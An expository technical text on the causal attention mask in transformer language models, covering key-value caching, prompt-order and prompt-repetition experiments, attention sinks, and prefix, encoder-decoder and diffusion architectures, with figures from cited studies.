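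Generation with a cache has two phases, which Pope and colleagues call prefill and decode. In prefill, the network processes the whole prompt in one forward pass, stores the keys and values of every position, and predicts the first token of the answer from the last position. In each decode step, it processes only the newest token. At every layer, it computes that token's query, key and value, compares the query with the stored keys and the token's own key, averages the values using the resulting weights, and adds the new key and value to the cache. It does not need the queries of earlier positions again because the outputs at those positions are already computed.

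Suppose the prompt has 1,000 tokens and the answer 100. Without a cache, the network processes 1,000 positions to produce the first token of the answer, 1,001 for the second and 1,099 for the hundredth:

$$1{,}000 + 1{,}001 + \dots + 1{,}099 = 104{,}950$$

With a cache, the network processes the prompt's 1,000 positions once and then one position for each of the first 99 tokens of the answer, 1,099 in all. It doesn't process the hundredth token because the answer ends there. The cache reduces the number of positions processed by a factor of about 95. At PaLM 540B's 1.08 trillion operations per token, the total falls from 113 quadrillion operations to 1.2 quadrillion.

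The attention scores add to the saving. Position $t$ needs $t$ scores per head and layer, one for each position it may draw on. Without a cache, the 100 passes require 55.2 million scores per head and layer. With a cache, the number is

$$1 + 2 + \dots + 1{,}099 = 604{,}450$$

or about 91 times fewer. In general, as *Context Compaction for World Models* (2026) puts it, the work for the next token after $L$ tokens grows with $L^2$ without a cache and with $L$ when there is one. The first pass over the prompt still grows with $L^2$ in both cases.

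The cost of the cache is memory. Li, Wang and Chen (2026), in *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy*, give its size for one text as

$$2 \times L \times H \times D \times S \times b \ \text{ bytes}$$

for $L$ layers, $H$ key-value heads of length $D$, $S$ stored positions and $b$ bytes per number. With PaLM 540B's 118 layers and single key-value head of length 256, the 1,099 positions of the example take up 133 megabytes at two bytes per number. A model of about 70 billion parameters with 80 layers and eight key-value heads of length 128 needs 43 gigabytes for a text of 131,072 tokens.

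The network also has to read the cache again at every step. Li and colleagues calculate that $T$ decode steps after a prompt of $S$ tokens read $TS + T(T-1)/2$ stored positions in total. The 99 decode steps in the example read 103,851 positions, nearly as many as the network would recompute without a cache. The cache helps because reading a position takes much less work than recomputing it. Pope and colleagues found that for short texts in small batches, loading the parameters took up most of the memory time. With 512 texts of more than 2,000 tokens each, loading the cache took longer than loading the parameters.

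A model can also reuse a cache across requests. On 64 chips, PaLM 540B with eight-bit parameters took 1.9 seconds to process 64 tokens from a user, consult 1,920 cached tokens of earlier conversation and write a 64-token reply. Two requests that begin with the same tokens have the same keys and values for those tokens, so fixed instructions at the start of a chatbot's prompts need processing only once for all its users. Li and colleagues' SGLang system finds the longest beginning that a new request shares with stored ones and computes only the rest. Changing a word in a prompt makes the cache invalid from that word on, so a change near the start of a long prompt loses far more of the cache than one near the end.

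Cached and uncached runs are mathematically equal but not always equal in practice, because computers round and the two methods add the same numbers in a different order. Chodavarapu and Xu (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalence*, had three small open models answer school mathematics questions with and without a cache, using 16-bit numbers. The two answers differed somewhere in every case, even when the software always picked the most probable token. With 32-bit numbers, the chosen tokens no longer differed, which points to rounding as the cause.

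However, the 100% rate is surprisingly high. In the worst case Patel and colleagues measured with 16-bit numbers, changing the text length altered the most likely token at 0.06% of positions. At that rate, only about 7% of 128-token answers, the maximum length in Chodavarapu and Xu's experiment, would differ. The two experiments used different 16-bit formats and compared different things, but the gap is large enough to suggest that something in Chodavarapu and Xu's set-up contributed.

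### What the causal mask is not

The causal mask is a rule inside the network, whereas left-to-right generation is a procedure that software carries out around it. *Breaking Symmetry When Training Transformers* (2024) notes that people use "causal attention" for both. The mask matters mainly during training, when the network generates nothing. In a decode step with a cache, the newest token is the last one, so there are no later positions to mask. A network without a causal mask could also generate text from left to right if the software reran it on the whole text after every token, though a key-value cache would not help.

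A padding mask also sets attention scores to minus infinity, but it blocks filler tokens rather than later positions. Training programs process texts in batches, and all texts in a batch need the same length, so the software pads the shorter ones with meaningless tokens. If one text is "So long and thanks for" and another is "So long", the second gets three filler tokens. Bidirectional models need padding masks just as much. BERT's training uses "masking" in another sense. As Phuong and Hutter explain, the software replaces some input tokens with a placeholder that the network has to fill in, and attention remains unrestricted.

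The ordinary causal mask doesn't limit how far back a position can attend, so the last position of a long text can attend to the first. A sliding window limits how far back each layer can attend, but information from outside the window can still reach a position in stages, through several layers. Yang shows that with a window of $w$ positions, including the current one, $L$ layers reach back $L(w-1)$ positions. A model with 32 layers and a window of 128 could therefore draw on tokens up to 4,064 positions earlier.

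Reach in this sense is only an upper limit on what a model uses. Yang trained several 20-layer models with about 205 million parameters and compared their perplexity, a measure of prediction error (lower is better). Perplexity was 23.3 with only sliding-window layers, 21.5 with only full-attention layers, and 21.3 with fifteen sliding-window layers and five full-attention layers.

Finally, "causal" here means only that later inputs do not affect earlier outputs, and does not refer to cause and effect. In "The road was wet because it rained", the rain is the cause, but the mask lets *rained* draw on *wet* and not the reverse. Some networks do use attention masks to look for causes. *Mask2Cause* (2026) describes one for data in which several quantities change over time. Its mask has an adjustable number for each pair of quantities, and training sets these numbers to represent which quantity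 influences which. A language model's causal mask has no such numbers.

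## What earlier positions cannot know

In "She put the bat back in its cage" and "She put the bat back in its bag", the last word determines whether the bat is an animal or a piece of sports equipment. That word comes four tokens after *bat*. In a decoder-only model, the hidden state at *bat* is the same in both sentences, in every layer, because it depends only on "She put the bat". At best it represents both readings, weighted by how likely each is given those four words.

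### Does the last position make up for it?

Although earlier positions cannot attend to later words, the model can still use the whole prompt during generation. It predicts from the last position, which can attend to everything before it. If the prompt continues "What kind of bat was it?", the positions in the question can combine information from both *bat* and *cage*.

The hidden state at *bat* can't depend on the later word *cage*, so the last position receives an ambiguous representation of *bat* and has to resolve it. It has to do the same for every earlier token whose role depends on later text, with only one hidden state per layer. Resolving one ambiguous noun is easy, but comparing four possible answers with a 300-word passage is harder. The mathematics doesn't prevent a trained network from doing this, so whether the mask hurts performance depends on what actual models do. Researchers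 can test this by rearranging the prompt, because the mask lets each part draw only on what comes before it.

### Passage first or passage last

In *Lost in the Prompt Order*, Ok and Lee (2026) gave 21 decoder-only models multiple-choice reading tests in two formats. One format put the passage before the question and four options, and the other put it after them. Both ended by asking for a letter from A to D, and the letter with the highest probability counted as the answer. The models came from the Llama 3, Qwen and Gemma 2 families and had 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. Two of the four tests, RACE-M and RACE-H, come from English exams in Chinese middle and high schools. SciQ covers science and LogiQA covers logical reasoning.

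Average accuracy was 69.26% with the passage first and 54.54% with the passage last, a gap of 14.72 percentage points. Every model had a gap, from 10.0 points for Llama 3.2 1B to 18.6 for the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 1.5B. With the passage last, the models did about as well as with no passage.

Accuracy was more than 20 points higher with the passage first than with it last on both RACE tests, but only 6 to 7 points higher on SciQ and LogiQA. Ok and Lee attribute this to length, because the RACE passages are several times longer. SciQ and LogiQA also leave less room for a gap, since the models scored 87% on SciQ even with the passage last and only 39% on LogiQA with the passage first.

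### Other explanations for the gap

The accuracy gap between the two formats may exist because the passage-first format was more common in the models' training data. If instruction tuning, the later stage of training on requests and answers, were responsible, tuned models should have a larger gap than their untuned versions. In nine matched pairs, the gap was 14.70 points for the untuned models and 14.12 for the tuned ones. Adding five solved examples in the passage-last format to the prompt raised accuracy by only 3.1 points on average. These results weaken the explanation but do not rule it out, because the untuned models had already trained on large amounts of ordinary text, where a question about a passage probably tends to follow it, and five of the 21 models gained 7 points or more from the examples.

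The models could usually still recall the options after a long passage. When Ok and Lee asked them to repeat the options word for word, they succeeded in 94.7% of cases with the passage last and 93.5% with the passage first, so recall was not the problem.

Models that don't apply the causal mask to the prompt provide a further check. The gap was 2.30 points for Flan-T5, a family of encoder-decoder models, and 0.02 for encoder-only models such as BERT. The BERT result means little because these models scored 21% to 24% in both formats, about the same as guessing. Flan-T5 is a better control, since its largest version scored 77.4% with the passage first and 76.0% with it last. Dream, a 7-billion-parameter model that fills in text using bidirectional attention, scored about 78% in both formats. FalconMamba, which has no attention but processes text strictly from left to right, had a gap of 18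 points. The gap therefore seems to come from left-to-right processing in general.

The mask explains why order matters, but not why the passage-first format works better, since passage tokens cannot draw on the question when the passage comes first, and the options cannot draw on the passage when it comes last. Ok and Lee argue that with the passage last, the model has to match the options with the evidence in a single step at the final position. The passage tokens could do some of the matching, since they come after the options and can attend to them in every layer, but the results suggest that the models make little use of this.

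### Changing what the options can draw on

Ok and Lee also intervened in the models to test the mechanism directly.

| Format | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Passage first | 69.26% |
| Passage first, no attention from options to passage | 42.46% |
| Passage last | 54.54% |
| Passage last, option states copied from the passage-first run | 60.49% |
| Passage last, options repeated after the passage | 62.76% |

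Blocking the options' access to the passage with an extra mask lowered accuracy by 26.8 points, to well below its level when the passage came last. The paper's main text gives drops of between 25 and 28 points for all three model families, but the drops in its results for individual models average about 40 points for Qwen, 13 for Llama and 11 for Gemma. Qwen2.5 3B fell from 97.8% to 24.5% on SciQ, although it scored 93% there with the passage last. Losing access to the passage would not by itself reduce a model to guessing, so the blocking must have disrupted the Qwen models in some other way too. The drops for Llama and Gemma are probably a better measure of what the options gain from the passage.

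The copying experiment ran each question in both formats and copied the hidden states of the option tokens from the passage-first run into the passage-last run, in roughly the upper half of the layers. This raised accuracy by 6.0 points on average. Qwen gained about 9 points and Gemma 7, while the Llama models gained nothing on average. Repeating the options after the passage, which needs no access to the network's internals, raised accuracy by 8.2 points and helped every model.

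Ok and Lee also asked for a chain of thought, whose tokens come after the whole prompt and can draw on the options and the passage together. The gap shrank to 7.47 points, mostly because passage-first accuracy fell to 58.11%. Passage-last accuracy also fell, to 50.64%. The scoring method was different, so these accuracies are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, and the result is weak evidence that reasoning helps.

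All of these results come from small models. Ok and Lee also tested one large commercial model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, with its built-in reasoning switched off. It scored 87.35% with the passage first and 75.50% with the passage last, a gap of 11.84 points. Without the passage it scored 66.43%, so unlike the smaller models it made some use of a passage that came last. When the prompt asked for a chain of thought before answering, the scores rose to 92.90% and 90.93%, and the gap fell to 1.97 points.

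### Distance from the answer

Repeating the options after the passage produces option states that can draw on the passage, and it also moves the options closer to the answer. Ok and Lee found that the gap was 22.4 points when the correct option was A and only 9.9 when it was D, the option nearest the passage. The mask cannot explain this difference, since D has no more access to the passage than A. The reason may be distance, or a tendency to choose D when the evidence is unclear.

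*Ask Twice, Look Twice* (Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues, 2026) found that distance matters in models that answer questions about images, where each image becomes hundreds or thousands of tokens. On a benchmark that counts a group of related questions as correct only if every answer in it is correct, Qwen3-VL-8B got 27.0% of groups right with the question before the image and 35.1% with the question after it.

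When the question came first, the image tokens could draw on it, and their hidden states shifted towards the things it asked about. However, the answer position's attention to the question peaked at only 6.8%, against 14.8% when the question came right before the answer. Blocking attention from the answer position to the question lowered accuracy on a set of yes/no questions by 5.6 points when the question came last, but did not lower it when the question came first. The answer position was therefore not drawing on the question directly in the question-first format. Repeating the question after the image raised the group score to 35.0%, while up to 120 filler tokens made no difference.

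The objection also fails for a reason unrelated to the hidden states of earlier tokens. The last position can attend to the whole prompt, but in practice it may barely use a distant part of it. Ok and Lee's copying experiment separates the effect of hidden states from that of distance, because it changes what the option states contain without changing any distances. It recovered 6.0 of the 14.72 points, and distance may explain part of the rest.

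### Giving the model the prompt twice

A simple remedy is to send the whole prompt twice. In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) tried this on seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3, in February and March 2025. They told the models not to reason and used ten test set-ups, for 70 comparisons. Repetition was significantly better in 47 and significantly worse in none. The threshold for significance was lenient (p < 0.1), but chance alone would produce only three or four such wins.

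Repeating a prompt helps because tokens in the second copy can attend to the whole first copy. In "She put the bat back in its cage. She put the bat back in its cage," the second *bat* can attend to the first *cage*, so its hidden state can represent the animal. A 100-token prompt has 10,000 ordered pairs of tokens, counting each token paired with itself, and the causal mask permits attention in 5,050 of them. When the prompt is repeated, each token in the second copy can attend to all 100 tokens of the first, so all 10,000 pairings become available. The hidden states in the first copy do not change, but the last position can draw on those in the second copy instead. Bidirectional attention would still offer more, since the second copy can draw only on first-copy states computed without access to later text.

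*Some Tokens Behave like Magnets* (2026) studies how language models organise text internally. Its method needs hidden states that reflect a whole paragraph, so the researchers fed each paragraph to the models twice and analysed only the second copy.

Leviathan and his co-authors designed one test to show the effect of prompt repetition at its strongest. The prompt lists 50 names and then asks for the 25th. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite answered correctly 21.33% of the time with one copy of the prompt and 97.33% with two. The question comes after the names in the first copy, so the model can use it when processing the names only in the second copy. On multiple-choice tests, repetition also helped more when the options came before the question. As a control, they padded the prompt with full stops to the length of the repeated prompt, and this did not improve accuracy.

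When the models reasoned step by step, repeating the prompt improved results in 5 of 28 comparisons, worsened them in 1 and made no significant difference in 22. Repetition probably made little difference because reasoning often begins by restating the question, which already gives the model a second copy.

Repeating the prompt does not make answers longer, but it doubles the prompt's key-value cache and roughly quadruples the number of attention scores. *PARTREP* (Widjaja, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reduces this overhead by repeating only about 15% of the prompt's tokens. It picks the tokens that are hardest for the model to predict from the preceding text, on the theory that the surrounding words cannot supply their content. A small additional network estimates this difficulty from the hidden states partway through the model's layers, which avoids a full extra pass.

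Qwen2.5 3B's accuracy over seven tests averaged 66.9% with one copy of the prompt (236 tokens in the cache), 68.5% with full repetition (471 tokens) and 68.3% with partial repetition (280 tokens). These gains are much smaller than the gap between Ok and Lee's two formats, and full repetition sometimes lowered accuracy. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Qwen2.5 3B fell from 62.5% to 60.3% with full repetition and Google's Gemma 4 E4B fell from 74.0% to 72.9%, while partial repetition raised them to 63.2% and 75.8%. Widjaja and colleagues suggest that the longer prompt itself may cause the losses. Repeating randomly chosen tokens worked much less well than repeating the unpredictable ones, so extra length alone doesn't explain the benefit.

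### Why early tokens have more influence

The mask gives information from early tokens more routes to the last position. Suppose a text has five tokens and the network has three layers, and in each layer information can stay where it is or move to a later position. Information from the first token can then reach the last position by 15 routes, such as moving there directly in any one of the three layers or stopping at the third token on the way. The second token has 10 routes, the third 6, the fourth 3 and the fifth only one, which is to stay in place. Without the mask, each token would have 25.

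The causal mask can weight the result heavily toward early tokens. If every position in a five-token sequence divided its attention evenly among the positions it may attend to, the last position after three layers would hold a mixture of 67% first token, 21% second, 8% third, 3% fourth and less than 1% fifth. A trained model does not behave like this, because real attention is far from even and the running sum preserves each position's own content. But the model has to learn attention patterns that counteract the bias toward early tokens.

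Lee's 2025 review, *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers*, describes early tokens as having a longer "runway" because later positions process their content repeatedly. The last token has no later positions, and its position must also fit the entire text into one hidden state. Lee reports that when two texts differ only in their last token, their final hidden states can become arbitrarily similar as the texts get longer. This is a problem for a decoder-only model, which makes its prediction from the final hidden state.

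One experiment suggests that earlier text may have more influence in practice. *MisleadQA* (2026) gave models a question with its options, followed by a correct passage and a false one in either order. The models chose the answer that the false passage suggested in 38.10% of cases when it came first and in 3.91% when it came second. Tokens in a correct passage that comes second can attend to the false passage before it, but they cannot change that passage's hidden states. However, the first passage was also closest to the question, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of coming first from the effect of being near the question.

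### Attention to the first token

The first token of a text can attend only to itself, so it never takes in anything from the rest of the text. Many models start every text with the same special marker, and the hidden state there is then the same for every prompt. Even so, later positions often give it a very large share of their attention, whatever the text is about. Researchers call such a token an attention sink.

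Lee reviews several explanations. The softmax makes a head put its weight somewhere even when nothing in the text is relevant, and the first token is always available. Models also learn to give that token a value close to zero. If a head puts 90% of its weight there, only the other 10% contributes much to its output, so the head adds little to the running sum. This may be useful, since it could keep the hidden states from becoming too similar as they mix over many layers. Attempts to remove the sink have made models worse.

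Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *BOS Summary*, propose using this position to carry information about the prompt. (BOS stands for "beginning of sequence", the marker at the start.) While the model processes the prompt, their method lifts the mask for the first token in one layer only:

$$M_{1,s} = 0 \quad \text{for every position } s \text{ in the prompt}$$

In that layer, the first token gathers a weighted average of the entire prompt. All later positions can draw on the result in the layers above, and the software stores it in the key-value cache. The rest of the mask stays the same, and the method adds no parameters. It is safe during generation because the prompt is already complete and the model doesn't have to predict any of its tokens. In ordinary training it would defeat the mask, since every position could get information about later tokens through the first one.

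The change does make the first token specific to the prompt. With Qwen3-VL-8B, Zhu's team could use that token's hidden state to pick out the right input among 500 in up to 97% of cases. On four text-only tests, the method raised the average score over step-by-step prompting alone from 56.2% to 60.9% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 68.0% to 70.8% for Gemma 3 12B. On one of these tests, which asks conversational questions about a passage, both models did slightly better when they answered directly.

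The reason the method helps is less clear. The share of attention going to the first token fell by 52 points in Qwen3-VL-8B and by only 2 in Llama 3.1 8B, yet the method's lead over the next-best one was larger in Llama. So freeing up attention for the rest of the prompt cannot be the whole explanation. Zhu and colleagues also chose the layer separately for each model and test, using a tenth of the data, although accuracy varied little from layer to layer. An earlier method, OutRo, similarly lifted the mask for attention sinks in models that process video and sound, and its developers reported only marginal gains from that step alone.

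## Models that drop or loosen the causal mask

Zhu and colleagues lift the causal mask for one token in one layer. Other language models loosen it for whole stretches of text in every layer, or do without it. A grid can show the differences. In the example text "So long and thanks for all", the first three tokens are the prompt and the other three are the answer. Each row is for one token, and the letters in it mark the positions that token may draw on.

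```
         Causal        Encoder-only    Prefix        Encoder-
         decoder       and diffusion   model         decoder
So       x . . . . .   x x x x x x     x x x . . .   e e e . . .
long     x x . . . .   x x x x x x     x x x . . .   e e e . . .
and      x x x . . .   x x x x x x     x x x . . .   e e e . . .
thanks   x x x x . .   x x x x x x     x x x x . .   c c c d . .
for      x x x x x .   x x x x x x     x x x x x .   c c c d d .
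all      x x x x x x   x x x x x x     x x x x x x   c c c d d d
```

An encoder-only model such as BERT has no causal mask, so every position can attend to the whole text. It produces one output per input token, which suits classifying a text or filling in a hidden word, but it cannot continue a text to an arbitrary length.

A diffusion language model uses the same full grid to write text. The software adds placeholder tokens after the prompt, one for each token of the answer, and the network predicts all of them in one forward pass. The software keeps the most confident predictions, leaves the other placeholders, and runs the network again until none remain. After "So long and", the first pass might fill in *thanks* and *for*, and the second could use both to fill in *all*. In training, the program replaces a random share of the tokens in a real text with placeholders and penalizes the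 network only for its predictions at those positions.

A prefix language model lets all prompt positions attend to each other and applies the causal mask only to the answer. An encoder-decoder allows the same flow of information but processes the prompt and the answer in separate stacks of layers. In its grid, *e* marks attention within the encoder, *d* attention within the decoder, and *c* cross-attention from decoder to encoder. Every decoder layer attends to the encoder's final output, whereas each layer of a prefix model attends to the prompt's hidden states at that same layer.

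*Beyond Decoder-only* (2025) points out that a causal decoder's hidden states for the prompt do not depend on the answer, so the model resembles an encoder-decoder whose two halves share their parameters. Some services even process the prompt and generate the answer on separate hardware.

### Why the decoder-only design became standard

In 2021 the choice between encoder-decoder and decoder-only models was still open. T0, an encoder-decoder finetuned on many tasks, outperformed decoder-only models ten times its size on tasks that were new to it. Most of the largest models were still causal decoders, largely for practical reasons. One stack handles both input and output, and every token gives a training signal. The model also predicts the next token both in training and in use, so people can try a new task just by writing a prompt.

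BigScience, the research collaboration behind the 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM, tested the alternatives before settling on a design. In *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?*, Wang, Roberts and colleagues (2022) trained six models on 168 billion tokens of web text each, using about the same amount of computation for each model. The causal decoders and prefix models had 4.8 billion parameters. The encoder-decoders had 11 billion because each token passes through only one of their two stacks, so they need about twice the parameters to match the computation per token. The whole study used about a tenth as many chip-hours as PaLM's training.

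Each architecture trained on two tasks, in separate runs. In next-token prediction, the causal decoder learned from every token, but the prefix model and the encoder-decoder learned only from tokens after a random split point, where the causal mask applied. They therefore got half as many training signals on average. In gap-filling, 15% of the tokens were hidden in spans of about three, and the model wrote out the missing spans. Only about 18% of the tokens gave a signal in this task.

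Wang and colleagues tested the models before and after multitask finetuning on 13 billion tokens of varied tasks phrased as prompts. They used a suite of about 30 tasks from the research group EleutherAI, where guessing scores about 33%, and the 11 tasks from T0's evaluation, where guessing scores about 42%.

| Architecture and training task | EleutherAI, before finetuning | EleutherAI, after | T0 tasks, after |
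|---|---|---|---|
| Causal decoder, next token | 44.2% | 50.4% | 51.4% |
| Prefix model, next token | 43.5% | 48.9% | 54.0% |
| Encoder-decoder, next token | 39.9% | 44.2% | 45.8% |
| Causal decoder, gap-filling | – | 47.1% | 50.3% |
| Prefix model, gap-filling | – | 51.0% | 55.2% |
| Encoder-decoder, gap-filling | – | 51.3% | 60.6% |

Before finetuning, the causal decoder scored highest on EleutherAI's tasks, but only 0.7 points above the prefix model. On the T0 tasks, all three next-token models scored close to chance, as did the gap-filling models on EleutherAI's tasks at an earlier checkpoint. After finetuning, the encoder-decoder trained with gap-filling scored highest on both sets of tasks, by a wide margin on T0's. Its extra parameters may explain part of that lead.

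The two single-stack models trained on gap-filling best isolate the effect of the mask, since they had the same size, data and training task. Free attention within the prompt raised scores by 3.9 points on EleutherAI's tasks and 4.9 on T0's. With next-token prediction, it lowered scores by 1.5 points on EleutherAI's tasks and raised them by 2.6 on T0's, but the prefix model was trained on only half as many token predictions. EleutherAI's suite also somewhat favours causal decoders, and Wang and colleagues trace much of that advantage to LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage.

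### Converting one kind into another

A causal decoder and a prefix model have weight matrices of the same shapes, so Wang and colleagues could turn one into the other by switching the mask and continuing the training. A prefix model trained on gap-filling needed another 105 billion tokens of training after the switch to match a causal decoder trained from scratch on 168 billion, which is 1.6 times faster. Turning a causal decoder into a gap-filling prefix model took 51 billion tokens, 3.3 times faster than training from scratch. Turning an encoder-decoder into a causal decoder by giving the encoder an empty input worked worse than starting from scratch.

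After finetuning, a causal decoder that had been converted into a prefix model and trained further on gap-filling scored 52.3% on EleutherAI's tasks and 54.9% on T0's. A causal decoder trained on the same number of tokens scored 51.3% and 52.1%. One whose mask was switched only for the finetuning scored 52.3% and 52.0%, so the extra gap-filling helped only on the T0 tasks.

In *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?*, Le Scao, Wang and colleagues (2022) give these results as their reason for making BLOOM a causal decoder, which they could still convert later. They also found that a causal decoder barely needs position embeddings, because the mask carries information about word order. A 1.3-billion-parameter model scored 41.2% without any and 41.7% with learned ones.

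*Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?* (2025) also reports that next-token prediction followed by gap-filling makes better encoders than gap-filling alone. But converting a decoder to an encoder does not erase every difference between the two. *Seq vs Seq* (2025) compares encoders and decoders that share their data, architecture and training recipe. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, an encoder with 400 million parameters beat a decoder with a billion parameters that had continued its training as an encoder. The decoders did better on tasks that involve writing text.

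### Diffusion models lose the key-value cache

LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model from 2025, showed that diffusion models can compete at scale. The survey *Discrete Diffusion in Large Language and Multimodal Models* (2025) reports that it matched Llama 3 8B on a set of 15 standard tasks and beat GPT-4 at completing poems in reverse order. *From AR to Diffusion* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compares the instruction-tuned versions. LLaDA scored 78.6% and Llama 78.3% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but LLaDA scored only 47.6% to Llama's 59.8% on the programming test HumanEval. LLaDA was trained on 2 trillion tokens and Llama on 15 trillion.

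Speed is the bigger problem, because bidirectional attention rules out the key-value cache and the network must reprocess the whole text at every step. *Reviser* (2026) estimates that to write 128 tokens, LLaDA needs about 62 times as much arithmetic as Llama 3 8B when LLaDA takes 64 steps, and 124 times as much when it fills in one token per step.

In *Bifocal Diffusion Language Models*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how the causal mask affects a diffusion model's accuracy and speed. They started from the causal model Qwen3-1.7B and trained one diffusion version with the mask and one without, on the same 60 billion tokens. Their design, R2LM, adds a separate source of right-hand context to the causal version. The table gives average accuracy on seven multiple-choice tests and speed when generating 128 tokens for each of eight texts at once. The diffusion models took 32 steps.

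| Model | Accuracy | Tokens per second, 512-token prompts | Tokens per second, 4,096-token prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-1.7B, one token at a time | – | 404 | 362 |
| Diffusion, bidirectional | 46.7% | 483 | 53 |
| Diffusion, causal | 44.6% | 1,356 | 732 |
| Diffusion, R2LM | 47.7% | 1,154 | 683 |

With the longer prompts, the bidirectional model has to process 4,224 positions in every step, or 135,168 over 32 steps. A model with a cache processes the prompt once and then 128 positions per step, or 8,192 in all. That is 16.5 times fewer positions, close to the measured 13.8-fold difference in speed.

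The cached version pays for its speed with context, because a placeholder under the causal mask cannot draw on tokens that the model has already filled in further to the right. Chen and colleagues express the loss at position $i$ as

$$\Delta_i = H(x_i \mid \text{left}) - H(x_i \mid \text{left}, \text{right}) \ge 0$$

where $H$ is the average uncertainty about the token $x_i$, and "left" and "right" stand for the known tokens on either side of it. More context never hurts an ideal predictor, so the loss cannot be negative.

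Trained models fall short of ideal predictors, though. The bidirectional version scored 11 points lower than the causal one on OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science. On average, it beat the causal version by 5.3 points on the two tests with single-token answers, but by only 0.9 on the five with longer answers. A single-token answer has nothing useful to its right, so the gain there probably comes from letting prompt tokens attend to each other in both directions.

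### Restoring the mask wholly or in part

Block diffusion is a compromise between causal and bidirectional attention. The model fills in one block of text at a time, typically 32 to 128 tokens. Tokens attend freely within their block, and a causal mask applies between blocks, so the software can cache each block once it is complete. Blocks of one token give the ordinary causal mask, and a single block as long as the text gives full bidirectional attention. The left-hand grid shows blocks of two tokens.

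```
         Blocks of     Causal prompt,
         two tokens    free answer
So       x x . . . .   x . . . . .
long     x x . . . .   x x . . . .
and      x x x x . .   x x x . . .
thanks   x x x x . .   x x x x x x
for      x x x x x x   x x x x x x
all      x x x x x x   x x x x x x
```

The right-hand grid reverses a prefix model, with a causal prompt and unrestricted attention in the answer. In *PreDiff-LM*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) used this pattern to turn GPT-2 Medium into a diffusion model. Perplexity was 28.7, against 34.1 when they removed the mask everywhere. They argue that the parameters were trained to process prompts under the causal mask and work best if the prompt keeps it.

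A diffusion model can also use the ordinary causal mask without giving up right-hand context. *WeDLM* (Liu, He et al., 2025) does this by reordering the network's input tokens. Suppose the model has settled *So*, *long*, *for* and *all*, but not the two tokens between *long* and *for*. WeDLM puts the four known tokens first and placeholders for the two missing tokens last, and each token keeps its original position number. The placeholders can then attend to *for* and *all* under an ordinary causal mask, and RoPE still encodes the correct distances.

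Liu and colleagues built their model from Qwen3-8B. It wrote answers to mathematics problems about three times as fast as the original running on vLLM, an optimised serving system, and up to ten times as fast on very predictable text. It averaged 77.4 across their tests, against 75.1 for the instruction-tuned Qwen3-8B. The model had also trained on 110 billion more tokens, so the better score may not come from the new method of generation.

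R2LM keeps causal attention and adds a small network that scans the text from right to left. After every fourth layer, this network adds a summary of the later positions to each hidden state. It processes the prompt once and then scans only the answer, so the cached prompt stays valid. In a shorter experiment, Chen and colleagues tested a left-to-right version of the network with the same number of parameters. It raised perplexity from 178 to 374, while the right-to-left version lowered it to 42, so the benefit came from the right-hand context, not the added parameters.

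Ma and colleagues compared the same two masks as Chen and got the opposite result. They adapted a causal 7-billion-parameter model to block diffusion and tested it with and without the causal mask inside the blocks. The causal version scored 90.6% on GSM8K and 54.9% on HumanEval, while the bidirectional version scored 82.0% and 42.2%. Their model had only 2.6 billion tokens of further training to adjust to a new mask, compared with 60 billion in Chen's experiment. The tests also differed. Chen's models only scored ready-made answers, while Ma's had to write them, and a model that is writing can gain from the tokens to its right only if they are already filled in.

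### LLaDA fills in text roughly from left to right

In principle, a diffusion model can fill in its placeholders in any order. LLaDA's software chooses which to fill by confidence, not position, as *Thinking Out of Order* (2026) describes. Yet when Ma and colleagues had LLaDA-8B settle one token per step, it filled in the text almost strictly from left to right. *Lost in Diffusion* (2026) reports the same pattern, with reversals of only one or two tokens. This is probably because the token right after the known text is usually the easiest to predict.

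The order depends on the settings, however. Ma and colleagues found that LLaDA, when decoding four tokens per step, filled in the beginning and the end first and then worked inwards. He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Parallel Decoding in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, traced the order on one mathematics problem with 256 placeholders. In its standard mode, where LLaDA must finish each block of 32 tokens before starting the next, the order was cleanly left to right. Without blocks, the order was still broadly left to right, but the model filled in some stretches of the arithmetic late.

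The diffusion model Dream also generated text roughly from left to right under its default settings. When He and colleagues made it always choose the most probable token, it filled in the end first. Nearly all the placeholders became end-of-text markers, leaving only three tokens for the answer.

A diffusion model can lose accuracy by filling in the end of an answer too early. It often assigns high confidence to the end because the format is predictable, even if it has not yet done the calculation. In one experiment by He and colleagues, accuracy rose from 57.0% to 62.3% when the software held back the final answer until everything else was complete, and to 72.0% when it also held back each intermediate result until the numbers it depended on were filled in.

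If a model fills in text strictly from left to right, the positions to the right of each new token hold only placeholders, so Chen's $\Delta_i$ is zero and bidirectional attention within the answer has drawbacks but almost no benefit. *Fast and Fluent Diffusion Language Models via Convolutional Decoding and Rejective Fine-tuning* (2025) draws a similar conclusion and finds a clear benefit only where the text on both sides is already given, as when a model fills a gap in a document.

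### Removing the mask to make text embeddings

Some uses of a language model, such as text embedding, don't require it to generate text. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a whole text, and search software compares embeddings to find passages that match a query. Under the causal mask, only the last position can draw on the entire text, so many developers remove the mask from a trained decoder-only model and then train the model on pairs of matching texts.

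Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Causal2Vec*, compared models with and without the causal mask on 30 embedding tests. Removing the mask lowered the average score for most of the base models, which they attribute to the mismatch between pretraining and finetuning. The exception was Mistral-7B, which they attribute to its unusual pretraining. The mismatch explanation fits what Wang and colleagues found. In their study, switching the mask helped once the model had trained on another 51 billion tokens, while Lin's models had about 1.5 million training examples in which to adapt.

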